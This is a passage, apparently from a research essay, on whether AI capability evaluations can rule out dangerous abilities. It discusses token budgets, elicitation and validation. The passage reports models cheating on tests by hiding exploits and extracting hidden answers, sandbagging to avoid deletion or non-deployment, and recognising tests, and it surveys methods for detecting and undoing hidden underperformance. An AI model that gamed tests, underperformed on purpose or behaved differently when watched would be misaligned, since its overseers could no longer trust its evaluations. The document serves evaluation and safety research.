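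METR limits this discretion by forbidding evaluators to use it to lower the total score, and suggests that an outside reviewer read the transcripts. But the definition of a "real" failure remains a weak point, because it includes failures that a better scaffold would fix if that scaffold would take a lot of work to build. Before Naptime, an evaluator might well have classed GPT-4 Turbo's failures as real. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses that it had not yet tried out in a full evaluation.

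The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes existing elicitation methods as inconsistent and hard to transfer between models and tasks. Its protocol treats elicitation as an experiment in which researchers set a baseline to compare their techniques with, choose a type of analysis, and run a small pilot study. They also guard against leaks between the tasks they use to improve the model and the tasks they use to score it.

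The researchers then fix gross failures, supply suitable tools and try the prompting techniques that might help. They may also generate many answers and choose the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. They record their findings in a standard format, including the techniques that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

The baseline lets AISI measure how much each technique adds. According to research AISI cites, elicitation can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute. An evaluator who skips elicitation could therefore mistake a strong model for a much weaker one. Even after elicitation, the evaluator doesn't know how much ability remains hidden, because there may be a better technique that nobody has tried. The token budget is easier to investigate, since a tester can raise it in steps and see how the score changes.

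### Raising the token budget

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests that the institute ran with the security company Irregular. Recent models made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Older models tended to get stuck early, so extra tokens mostly raised the cost.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details of a later, larger study, which AISI summarises in *More compute, more capability*. The study covered twelve models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between April 2025 and April 2026. Ten attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run, and five attempted The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with up to 100 million. Six models took five public tests of software, mathematics, medicine and general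 expert knowledge.

Each model had five runs at each hacking task and ten at each task in the public tests. It could keep submitting answers, and when a run became too long for it to read at once, it replaced the earlier parts with a summary. The researchers told the model whether its answers were correct in all the hacking runs and half of the public-test runs.

On the capture-the-flag tasks, success rose steadily with the token budget, and for about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only with at least 10 million tokens. With less than 30 million, no model completed The Last Ones, an attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The abstract of an earlier AISI study, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, gives 14 hours. In that study, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required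 no particular technical skill from the operator.

A fixed token budget affects long tasks most. AISI compared 78 of its own tasks with 211 software tasks from METR and found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a week's work billions. The relationship is loose, but it means a small budget prevents a model from finishing the hardest tasks without affecting the easy ones.

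AISI also estimated each model's 80% time horizon, the length of hacking task that it has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models, the horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The budget also affects how fast abilities appear to grow.

### Why a rising curve gives only a lower bound

A test that stops each run at 2 million tokens misses every success that would have come later in the run. Similarly, the one-year count of violent convictions in the Swedish study of people with schizophrenia was correct for that year but missed everyone who offended later. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solved from the moment the model first solves it, so a larger token budget can raise their score but never lower it. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is a lower bound on what the model can do.

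AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate on hacking tasks. Suppose the developer's model solves 12 of the 40 tasks with 2 million tokens, and two more with each doubling. It would reach the alarm of 16 at 8 million tokens and the threshold of 20 at 32 million. Many attackers could afford that, since AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

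To decide whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

This measure is how many percentage points the score would gain from a tenfold increase in budget at the current rate. Growth below 1 point counts as weak. In the developer's example, each doubling of the budget solves two more of the forty tasks. That is a gain of 5 points per doubling, or about 17 points per tenfold increase, so the curve is far from flat.

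By this standard, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens. But the standard is sensitive. With five runs at each of 71 tasks, two extra successes in the second half of the budget are enough to count as continued improvement. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one.

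The public tests gave more varied results:

| Test | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tried | Average gain from the extra budget | Models still improving at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Software | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | all |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | some |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | mostly newer ones |
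| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | a few |
| HealthBench (Hard) | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | none |

AISI's summary reports a gain of about 25% on the software tests between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The gains in the table are tiny because they are measured from a higher token limit. Published tests often already allow more than a million tokens, and most of the improvement has happened by the top of the usual range.

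HealthBench is the clear exception. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget more than 600 times larger added almost nothing. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. In HealthBench, the model answers medical questions without tools, and another AI model marks the answers against physicians' criteria. McFadyen and colleagues add that the models may lack the knowledge, or the marking or scaffold may be at fault.

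Even this plateau depends on how the model uses its tokens. When the researchers divided the largest token budget among ten separate attempts and counted only the best, the share of HealthBench answers above the median score rose from 50% to 78%. This may overstate the practical gain, because a user would need a way to pick the best answer. Still, a flat curve for one long run does not prove that the model has reached its limit.

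The best way to divide a token budget between attempts varies. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that they kept improving, though each tenfold increase eventually helped less. At the largest budgets, starting a new session helped more than extending the old one. On FrontierMath, however, McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A careful tester should therefore try both a single long attempt and several shorter ones.

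*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes another possible exception, BOTS v1, a test in which models investigate cyberattacks as defenders. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with about a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used. Agents often searched more after they had missed the important clue. This is weaker evidence than the HealthBench result because it compares different models, whereas McFadyen and colleagues gave the same models larger budgets.

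Published scores often leave out information needed to judge how much ability a test missed. *CT0* (2026), a paper about a cybersecurity model, notes that OpenAI scores its GPT-5 series on hacking by the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, while Anthropic reports scores with extended thinking switched on. Both choices favor the model, which is appropriate for a risk assessment. But according to the paper, neither company reports the token budget for each task, so a reader can't tell whether the score was still rising as the model used more tokens.

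### Scoring a model that cheats

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, its estimate of the model's ability depended mainly on how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

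| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate of Sol's time horizon is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest estimate put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR's tasks can't reliably measure a horizon anywhere near 270 hours.

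Each method makes an assumption about what Sol would have done if it had not cheated. It may have cheated because it couldn't solve the task honestly, or because cheating was quicker. Counting every cheat as a failure assumes it couldn't have solved any of those tasks, while counting every one as a success assumes it could have solved them all. Discarding the cheated attempts left gaps among the long tasks, which help explain why the middle interval is so wide.

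METR's standard method makes sense for ranking models, because otherwise a model could earn a high score without the skill the test is meant to measure. For a negative result, it is the least cautious choice, since it gives the lowest estimate of ability. In a hacking evaluation, the cheating may itself demonstrate the dangerous skill. A developer who wants to rely on a negative result should check whether it would still hold if the cheats were counted as successes. METR's own negative conclusion about Sol relied on other evidence.

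Rerunning the tasks would be better than choosing between these assumptions. METR's 2024 guidelines allow evaluators to alter and rerun a task if a clear bug made it differ from what its designers intended. This takes time, and a model that found one flaw may find another. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

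### Can a test set an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but can never show that it has no more. An evaluator has no principled way to tell whether elicitation has drawn out all of a model's ability. Further training, a new scaffold or an untried way of using the model might succeed where earlier attempts failed. A model might also learn a missing skill from what it reads during a task.

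In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves mathematically that no behavioural test can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model, however hard the evaluator works at elicitation. A safety argument that relies on behaviour alone must therefore assume that the model is cooperating. The proof starts from the idea that evaluators can judge only the differences they can perceive. For example, an examiner with basic French can catch a candidate who knows less, but a fluent candidate who imitates a beginner may look exactly like a real beginner. The proof doesn't show that evaluators will miss much if the model is trying its best.

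Other evaluators aim for a more limited claim. To assess misuse, a developer needs to know what the relevant people could get the model to do, which may be much less than everything it could ever do. AISI, for example, considers the skills, knowledge and computing power of different kinds of attacker. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this approach could work in principle. It requires several things to be true:

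- The evaluators are at least as skilled as the attackers and put in at least as much effort and computing power.
- They have equal or better access to the model, including a version that doesn't refuse and the means to train it further.
- Attackers can't steal or download the model and so gain the same access.
- The evaluators have thought of the ways in which attackers might use it.
- They test again when better elicitation methods appear.
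- The model is not deliberately holding back.

The evidence on token budgets suggests that evaluators can meet the first condition against amateurs. At AISI's average price of $10 per run, five runs at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, and a larger budget requires no special skill. But a serious attacker with a single target could use well over 50 million tokens. In a test by Epoch AI, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding software, a task that would take an engineer weeks. A billion tokens would cost at most about $1,200 at the rate of AISI's most expensive run, assuming that run used its whole budget.

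Naptime partly supports both sides. The original testers of GPT-4 Turbo used a much worse scaffold than skilled people could build, so their test didn't meet the first condition, and its failure doesn't show that a better-resourced test would also fail. But the testers couldn't tell from the 5% score that their scaffold was poor, so evaluators can believe they have matched the attackers and be badly wrong.

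Evaluators find it hardest to match attackers' efforts when a model has many users. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. It doesn't require them to rule out that another team might try a hundred strategies and find one that produced a large gain within a week. That is a reasonable limit on what one team can promise, but the users of a popular model will together try far more than a hundred strategies.

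Companies don't always say which attackers their elicitation is meant to match. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's framework 75% on this point. The company had committed to extrapolating its elicitation to the resources of the relevant attackers, but gave little detail about the resources it assumed they had.

Barnett and Thiergart seem right that no test score is an upper bound on ability. A negative result can still limit the estimated risk from amateurs and small groups who use a closed model, provided that the evaluators removed refusals, used large budgets and searched seriously for better scaffolds. Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that existing evaluations were very unlikely to meet these conditions. AISI's larger budgets have since addressed one of the shortcomings, but not all of them.

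The argument is much weaker against a state that might steal the model, and once the weights are public, it gives no reason to think evaluators have an advantage over attackers. It also doesn't cover a model that acts on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator had found. A safety margin can allow for some hidden ability, but it needs to be large. In the forty-task hacking example, the four-task margin between the alarm and the threshold covers only two doublings of the token budget and leaves nothing for a better scaffold.

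## What if the subject is hiding what it can do?

Larger token budgets and better scaffolds bring out more of a model's ability only if the model is trying to succeed. Clinicians who assess patients for release have never been able to assume that those patients are being open with them.

Psychologists call a person's attempt to appear harmless "faking good". *Introducing Machine Learning to Detect Personality Faking-Good in a Male Sample* describes it as alarmingly frequent in settings from job selection to forensic assessment. In dissimulation, a related behaviour, people obscure the truth without saying anything false. *Malingering of Psychotic Symptoms in Psychiatric Settings* notes that dissimulation is very hard to identify in psychosis, because real symptoms come and go. A patient who is calm in an interview may have recovered, be between episodes or be leaving things out.

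### How assessors check a patient's account

Assessors compare a patient's account with police and hospital records, and ask relatives or ward staff, as the MacArthur researchers did. Both checks can miss violence, and patients can most easily leave out violence that was never recorded. Most risk tools give weight to past violence. In *Dangerousness Predictions and the Maligned Forensic Professional*, Hall (1982) urged assessors to test whether people were distorting their accounts of past violence, using methods designed to detect faking good and faking bad.

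Tests of response style are one such method. A typical "impression management" scale asks about small faults that nearly everyone has, such as occasionally losing one's temper, and someone who denies them all may be giving too favourable a picture. But *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring* summarises reviews which found that the scores don't reliably correct people's descriptions of themselves, because they partly measure real traits, so an unusually scrupulous person can get the same score as a liar. Direct tests also found no relation between the scores and faking. This research is on personality testing in general, and the scales may do better or worse with violent offenders, but it gives little reason to clear someone because they passed one.

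Records and informants are more useful than repeated interviews, which depend on what the patient chooses to say. Testers have no such informants for a model, but they can retrain it and examine its internal activity.

### Refusal, sandbagging and evaluation awareness

A model that sandbags a hacking task appears to try but deliberately does worse than it could, whereas a model that refuses openly declines, usually because its developer trained it to. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues distinguish sandbagging from both refusal and ordinary failure by this strategic, context-dependent suppression of capability (*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, 2026).

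Evaluation awareness means only that the model recognises a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. A model that acts on it can raise its score as well as lower it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which that model recognised a web-search test and decrypted the test's answers.

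Researchers have seen evaluation awareness in many models without telling them to look for tests, but the evidence for spontaneous sandbagging is weaker. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review, points out that in the study that gave AI sandbagging its name, researchers instructed the model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. In another study, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model did worse than it did without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

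Nobody had told the second model to fail, so the review goes too far in comparing it with the first. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a similar case where a model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. Models have therefore sandbagged without being told to, but in situations that gave them a clear reason. None of these studies shows a model hiding a dangerous ability in a routine test before release.

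Developers could also cause sandbagging by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) suggests that a developer who tries to remove a dangerous ability might only suppress it, or that training a model not to refuse openly might leave hidden underperformance. Such a model would not be planning to deceive anyone, but its test score would be just as misleading.

### Planting concealment and trying to undo it

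Because natural cases are scarce, researchers make a model hide an ability and then see whether they can recover it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to give weak answers unless the prompt contained a password. Entering the password proves that the ability is still there, which a tester could not otherwise know. Later papers credit this work with showing that fine-tuning (further training) on correct answers can restore the locked ability.

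*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper, compared three ways to recover a hidden ability: prompting (for example, with worked examples), steering (changing the model's internal activity while it runs) and fine-tuning (changing the model itself). The researchers also built a second type of lock that was harder to undo. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability behind both types, while steering failed. On writing code, only fine-tuning recovered the ability behind the harder lock. The researchers recommend that evaluators fine-tune if they can.

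In 2026, Niyigaba and colleagues got a different result from the same two types of lock. They used the base version of a Mistral model and a version trained to follow instructions. The table gives accuracy after each attempt at recovery.

| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruction-trained | Harder lock, base | Harder lock, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
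| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

The researchers developed the last method themselves. Attention heads are the components that move information between words. The researchers picked out the heads whose links with related heads weakened most when the model was sandbagging. In a separate experiment, they told four models to sandbag and switched such heads off. In all 16 combinations they tried, this recovered more ability than switching off random heads. It lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models were answering honestly.

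No method was best for all four locked models. A tester who relied on fine-tuning the whole model would have recorded 18% for a model that reached 51% with five examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning also gave inconsistent results. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-32B, to sandbag on a general-knowledge test and then fine-tuned it five times, its accuracy averaged 64%, with a spread of about 19 points between runs. A cautious tester should therefore try several methods, each more than once, and take the highest score that can be reproduced on new questions.

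Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, tried to reverse the concealment inside the model, without retraining it. They worked with three small models and four kinds of planted sandbagging, and measured success as

recovery = (accuracy after the intervention − accuracy while sandbagging) / (honest accuracy − accuracy while sandbagging)

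A value of 1 means that the intervention restored everything. In the researchers' account, early layers of the model record an intention to sandbag, and a later layer uses that record when choosing the answer. If they overwrite the record between those two points, the model answers honestly. For three of the four kinds, one edit recovered the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. For the fourth and most robust kind, the edit failed at every layer. A second technique worked on that kind, but it reuses the internal activity that a password produces.

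### An auditing game

In these experiments, the researchers already know which models are hiding something. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, studied the harder problem of finding out. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to identify which ones were concealing abilities. Two were. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak underperformed only on hacking. The red team also gave two of the three honest models odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the blue team.

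In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and looking for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It rightly suspected Oak of sandbagging, but it also gave each honest model a more than 90% chance of sandbagging. It said it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

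In the second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models on a few correct answers. It now caught Cedar and cleared one of the honest models, but it became less suspicious of Oak and ended up judging two of the five models correctly. It ran out of time to train any model on the hacking tasks. Later analysis indicated that doing so would probably have exposed Oak.

The failure in the first phase is consistent with Mahran's proof that no behavioural test can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model. Cedar's imitation was inexact, but it was good enough to fool a determined team. The game involved one team and too few models to estimate how often such audits fail.

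Training was far better at removing the concealment than at detecting it. Training on one correct example of the task restored the full performance of both concealing models. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less to someone relying on a negative result, because they need to know what the model can do, whatever the reason for its earlier low score. Examples from a different task didn't work reliably, so a developer can't train a model on general-knowledge questions and assume that it will then show its full hacking ability.

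### What recovery can show

If a method fails to recover a planted ability, testers have good reason not to rely on it. Success is less informative, because planted concealment is convenient to study. Tan and colleagues could calculate their edit only because they had 40 questions for comparing the model's honest and sandbagging states. A tester facing natural concealment may have no honest state to copy. Without the model's honest accuracy, the tester also can't calculate the recovery score.

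Fine-tuning is limited instead by its need for correct examples, which are easy to find for a school science question but may not exist for an attack that nobody on the testing team could carry out. The experiments in which it worked also mostly used tasks with clear answers. Taylor and colleagues add that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of their own goals, since those models might adapt to resist.

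The difference could also help the tester. A model with planted concealment doesn't need to think about whether to underperform, so its written reasoning may show no sign of concealment. A model that has to work out a strategy may reveal it there, as the one with the mathematics goal did. Taylor and colleagues think current models are unlikely to be able to evade basic monitoring of this kind, but they warn that such monitoring is fragile. Recovering hidden capabilities in the laboratory therefore shows that a method can work, but not how often it would work on a new model.

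### How often do models recognise a test?

Published figures on evaluation awareness measure different things. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6, and Forkast reports results from the evaluator Apollo Research for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. The last figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

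| Model | Measure | Result | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Identified a test when asked afterwards | 45.5% | 12.5% (Opus 4.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mentioned the test without being asked | 2.3% | 11.0% (Opus 4.5) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Said it was in an alignment test | 16% | 43% (a version of GPT-5.5) |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs linked awareness to a choice it made | 43% | 36% (Opus 5.5) |
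| Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | Considered that it might be in an alignment test | 96% | not given |

IAPS cites the same Anthropic document for Opus 4.6 but reports that the model identified tests 80% of the time and its predecessor 72%, so the size of that increase is uncertain. Both accounts agree that Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than its predecessor while mentioning them less. A transcript that doesn't mention a test is therefore poor evidence that the model hasn't noticed one. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned a test in its experiments, but says it is likely that some had noticed without saying so.

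Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

Researchers disagree about how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing this awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it made such behaviour less common. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work on open-weight models in which adding or removing mentions of a test had small effects at most.

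In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task on which they tended to cheat, with or without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely changed that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). The author calls the result tentative, and the experiment tested only one very obvious cue.

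Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI found that telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference to its behavior (*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, 2026). Telling it what the test was for did make a difference, and a correct description had the opposite effect from an incorrect one. All six of their models also behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use, the reverse of what one would expect if they were trying to look good.

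These experiments measured how models tend to behave, so they don't show that any model hid an ability. cheema also objects that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognised tests without estimating how much this improved or worsened the model's behaviour.

### Why recognition matters even if the model is trying

A model that can't tell a test from real use can't choose to behave differently in the two, so its failures in the test are a fair guide to how it would do on the same tasks in use. If it can tell them apart, it may still be doing its best in the test, but the tester needs separate evidence of that before relying on its failures.

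A model that recognises only some tests can't hide much. Suppose a model could solve a task half the time but fails deliberately whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises each attempt independently with probability r, its observed success rate is

0.5 × (1 − r)

If r is 45.5%, it would succeed in about 27% of attempts and have a 96% chance of at least one success in ten. If r is 96%, those figures would fall to 2% and 18%. These values of r come from the table and are only illustrative, since recognition may be more or less common in hacking tests. A model that failed whenever it had the slightest suspicion would also hide more.

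Developers can try to make tests harder to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers take real conversations, with identifying details removed, and have a new model continue them. This probably works better for testing everyday behaviour than rare dangerous skills, since ordinary conversations rarely involve tasks like carrying out a long attack on a power grid.

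### When one policy governs every attempt

The rule of three treats each failure as new evidence, but a single decision to hide an ability could produce all of them. Let h be the chance that a dangerous model follows a policy of always failing in tests. If it doesn't follow the policy, it succeeds at each attempt with probability p. The chance that a dangerous model fails n times in a row is then

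h + (1 − h) × (1 − p)^n

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but h stays the same. The table takes p as 1%.

| Failures in a row | Chance if the model never hides | Chance if h is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 40% |
| 299 | 5.0% | 9.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | almost zero | 5.0% |

If a safe model always fails, these figures are also the likelihood ratios for a run of failures. With a prior of 40%, 1,000 failures would cut the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.003% if concealment were impossible. If h is 5%, the chance stays at about 3% however many more attempts the tester makes, and if h is 20%, at about 12%. Nobody knows h for a new model, and a tester can't learn it by counting failures.

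Testing on new tasks helps when failures are correlated within a task, but not if the subject's policy of underperforming covers the new tasks too. The red team hadn't trained Cedar on any of the blue team's test tasks, but Cedar still underperformed across many kinds of task. Before the blue team could retrain it, they put the chance that it was sandbagging at only 25%.

To get the chance of danger below the floor that h sets, a tester needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Suppose that fine-tuning on correct examples would expose nine in ten of the dangerous models that hide their ability. If the model still fails after this training, h falls from 5% to 0.5%, and enough failures could then bring the chance of danger down to about 0.3%. This result depends on the nine-in-ten figure, which is invented, and a developer would have to show that its own method did as well.

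## How can a test be shown to catch what it looks for?

Follow-up studies have estimated the sensitivity of violence tools. For AI tests, the figures used so far, such as a 70% sensitivity for the hacking test, were mostly invented. Validation replaces such figures with measured ones. Without it, a developer can report that a model failed the test, but not how often a dangerous model would also fail it.

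### Trying the test on a capable model

Biologists who test samples for a virus also test a positive control, a sample they know contains the virus. If the test misses it, they don't trust the test's other negatives. An AI tester can likewise run the whole procedure, with the usual prompts, tools and token budget, on models known to have the dangerous ability, and count how many it misses. In violence risk assessment, the equivalent is to give assessors old files that include people who were later violent, and count how many of those people they rate as low risk.

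Even one positive control can rule out some mundane explanations for a failure. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model may fail because the task is ambiguous or because the software running the test is broken. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, but GPT-6 Astra later solved it. If AISI kept the set-up the same, a missing file or a faulty scoring program can't explain Sol's failures, though a scaffold poorly suited to Sol still could.

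Estimating sensitivity takes many more controls. If a procedure flags all n capable models, the lowest sensitivity consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is 0.05^(1/n). This applies the reasoning behind the rule of three to successes instead of failures. The last column assumes 90% specificity.

| Capable models flagged | Lowest plausible sensitivity | Likelihood ratio of a negative result at that sensitivity |
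|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 55% | 0.50 |
| 10 of 10 | 74% | 0.29 |
| 30 of 30 | 90% | 0.11 |
| 100 of 100 | 97% | 0.03 |

A test that catches all five dangerous models it is tried on could still miss almost half of dangerous models. Few models have met the highest thresholds, and several versions from one company don't count as independent cases. A tester could get more controls by using versions saved during a capable model's training, or by measuring the test's sensitivity to a milder ability that many models have. With the milder ability, the tester would have to assume that the test works equally well for the dangerous one.

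The controls should also include models close to the threshold. Suppose that a poor scaffold makes every model fail 30% of the tasks it could otherwise solve. In the forty-task hacking suite, a model that could solve all forty would still score 28, well above the alarm at 16. A model that could solve 20, just enough to count as dangerous, would score 14 and pass. A tester who used only the strongest models as controls would conclude that the test worked. Models with planted concealment are also useful controls, but only for false negatives caused by concealment.

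Trials with human participants can also have positive controls. Active Site's laboratory trial compared beginners who had AI with beginners who didn't, and it could have added a third group with an experienced virologist to advise them. If hardly any of that group had finished the three tasks either, the trial would have been too short or too hard for any advice to make a visible difference, and the null result would be weak evidence about AI. If many had finished, the null result would be much more convincing. However, adding dozens of participants would have raised the cost of an already expensive trial.

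### Do the tasks match the danger?

A test can detect a skill perfectly and still miss the danger, because an attacker might use a different skill. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend working backwards from the decision the test is meant to inform. The evaluator identifies who might cause harm and how, works out which abilities would make a critical difference to them, and only then sets a threshold.

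In one example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of a model that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official is worried only about insiders, who already know the target and have access to its network. Moving from one machine to another inside the network is therefore a critical ability, but researching the target from outside is not. A possible threshold for moving between machines is doing so without standard security software detecting it.

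This makes the test easier to design but narrows what a negative result covers. A model that fails the test might still help an outsider who needs to find a way in. Anyone relying on the result therefore needs both the score and a list of the attackers and methods that the evaluators left out.

Gekker and colleagues also describe a dilemma in testing whether a model can find new software flaws. The model may remember a flaw from its training data, or look it up if it has internet access, but without internet access the test no longer resembles a real attack. Removing internet access is the more serious problem for a negative result, because it can make the model look less capable than it would be in an attacker's hands. Memory and searching can only make the model look more capable, so a failure despite them is still informative.

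Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined how well existing tests cover the possible dangers in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks by how well people already understood the risks:

| What the benchmark looks for | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks, with triggers fixed in advance | 170 |
| New forms of risks that people expect but don't fully understand | 33 |
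| Problems documented in other research but rarely treated as safety risks | 5 |
| Entirely unforeseen behaviour | 2 |

Only 72 of the benchmarks explicitly specified their risks. For 166, the only or main measure was a pass-or-fail rate, which counts a minor harm the same as a catastrophe. Only 36 distinguished degrees of severity. Yu and colleagues also warn against treating a proxy as the outcome, since halving a model's score for toxic language doesn't necessarily halve the harm the model does.

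Many of these benchmarks test for bias, offensive language or willingness to answer harmful requests, so the percentages may not hold for tests of hacking or biological skills. Capability tests probably have the same coverage problem, though, because they also consist of tasks that someone thought of in advance.

Even when the tasks cover the right subject, their format affects what a failure means. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then asks again with four cities to choose from, including Vientiane. Picking a city from a list shows less knowledge than naming it unaided. Batalis, a biochemist, gives a similar example from laboratory work, in which a model that can spot errors planted in a published protocol may not be able to help someone whose experiment has failed.

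Batalis is mainly concerned with people who read too much into a good score, but the two examples also apply to bad scores. In the first, failing the easier test is strong evidence of failing the harder one, because someone who can't pick Vientiane from four cities almost certainly can't name it unaided. In the second, a bad score is weaker evidence, because finding planted errors isn't clearly easier than troubleshooting. A model might be poor at proofreading protocols and still suggest the right fix when a user describes dead cells.

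*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies this logic to three hacking tests. HonestCyberEval shows the model the section of code that contains an artificial flaw, so it is cheap to run and much easier than a real attack. A model that clearly fails it is unlikely to manage a real attack, but a success shows little. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work, and CyberGym has a larger and more varied set of flaws but seems to cost the most. A regulator could therefore begin with the cheap test and require the others only for models that don't clearly fail it. None of the three covers every type of attack, and all of them omit codebreaking, for example.

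Researchers could check the assumption that a model which fails the easy test will also fail the hard one. They could run HonestCyberEval and CyberGym on the same twenty or thirty models and look for any that failed the first but did well on the second. Each such model would be a false negative for the easy test. There might be some, since a model that has learned from real flaws could be worse at recognising artificial ones.

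### Checking the test on new cases

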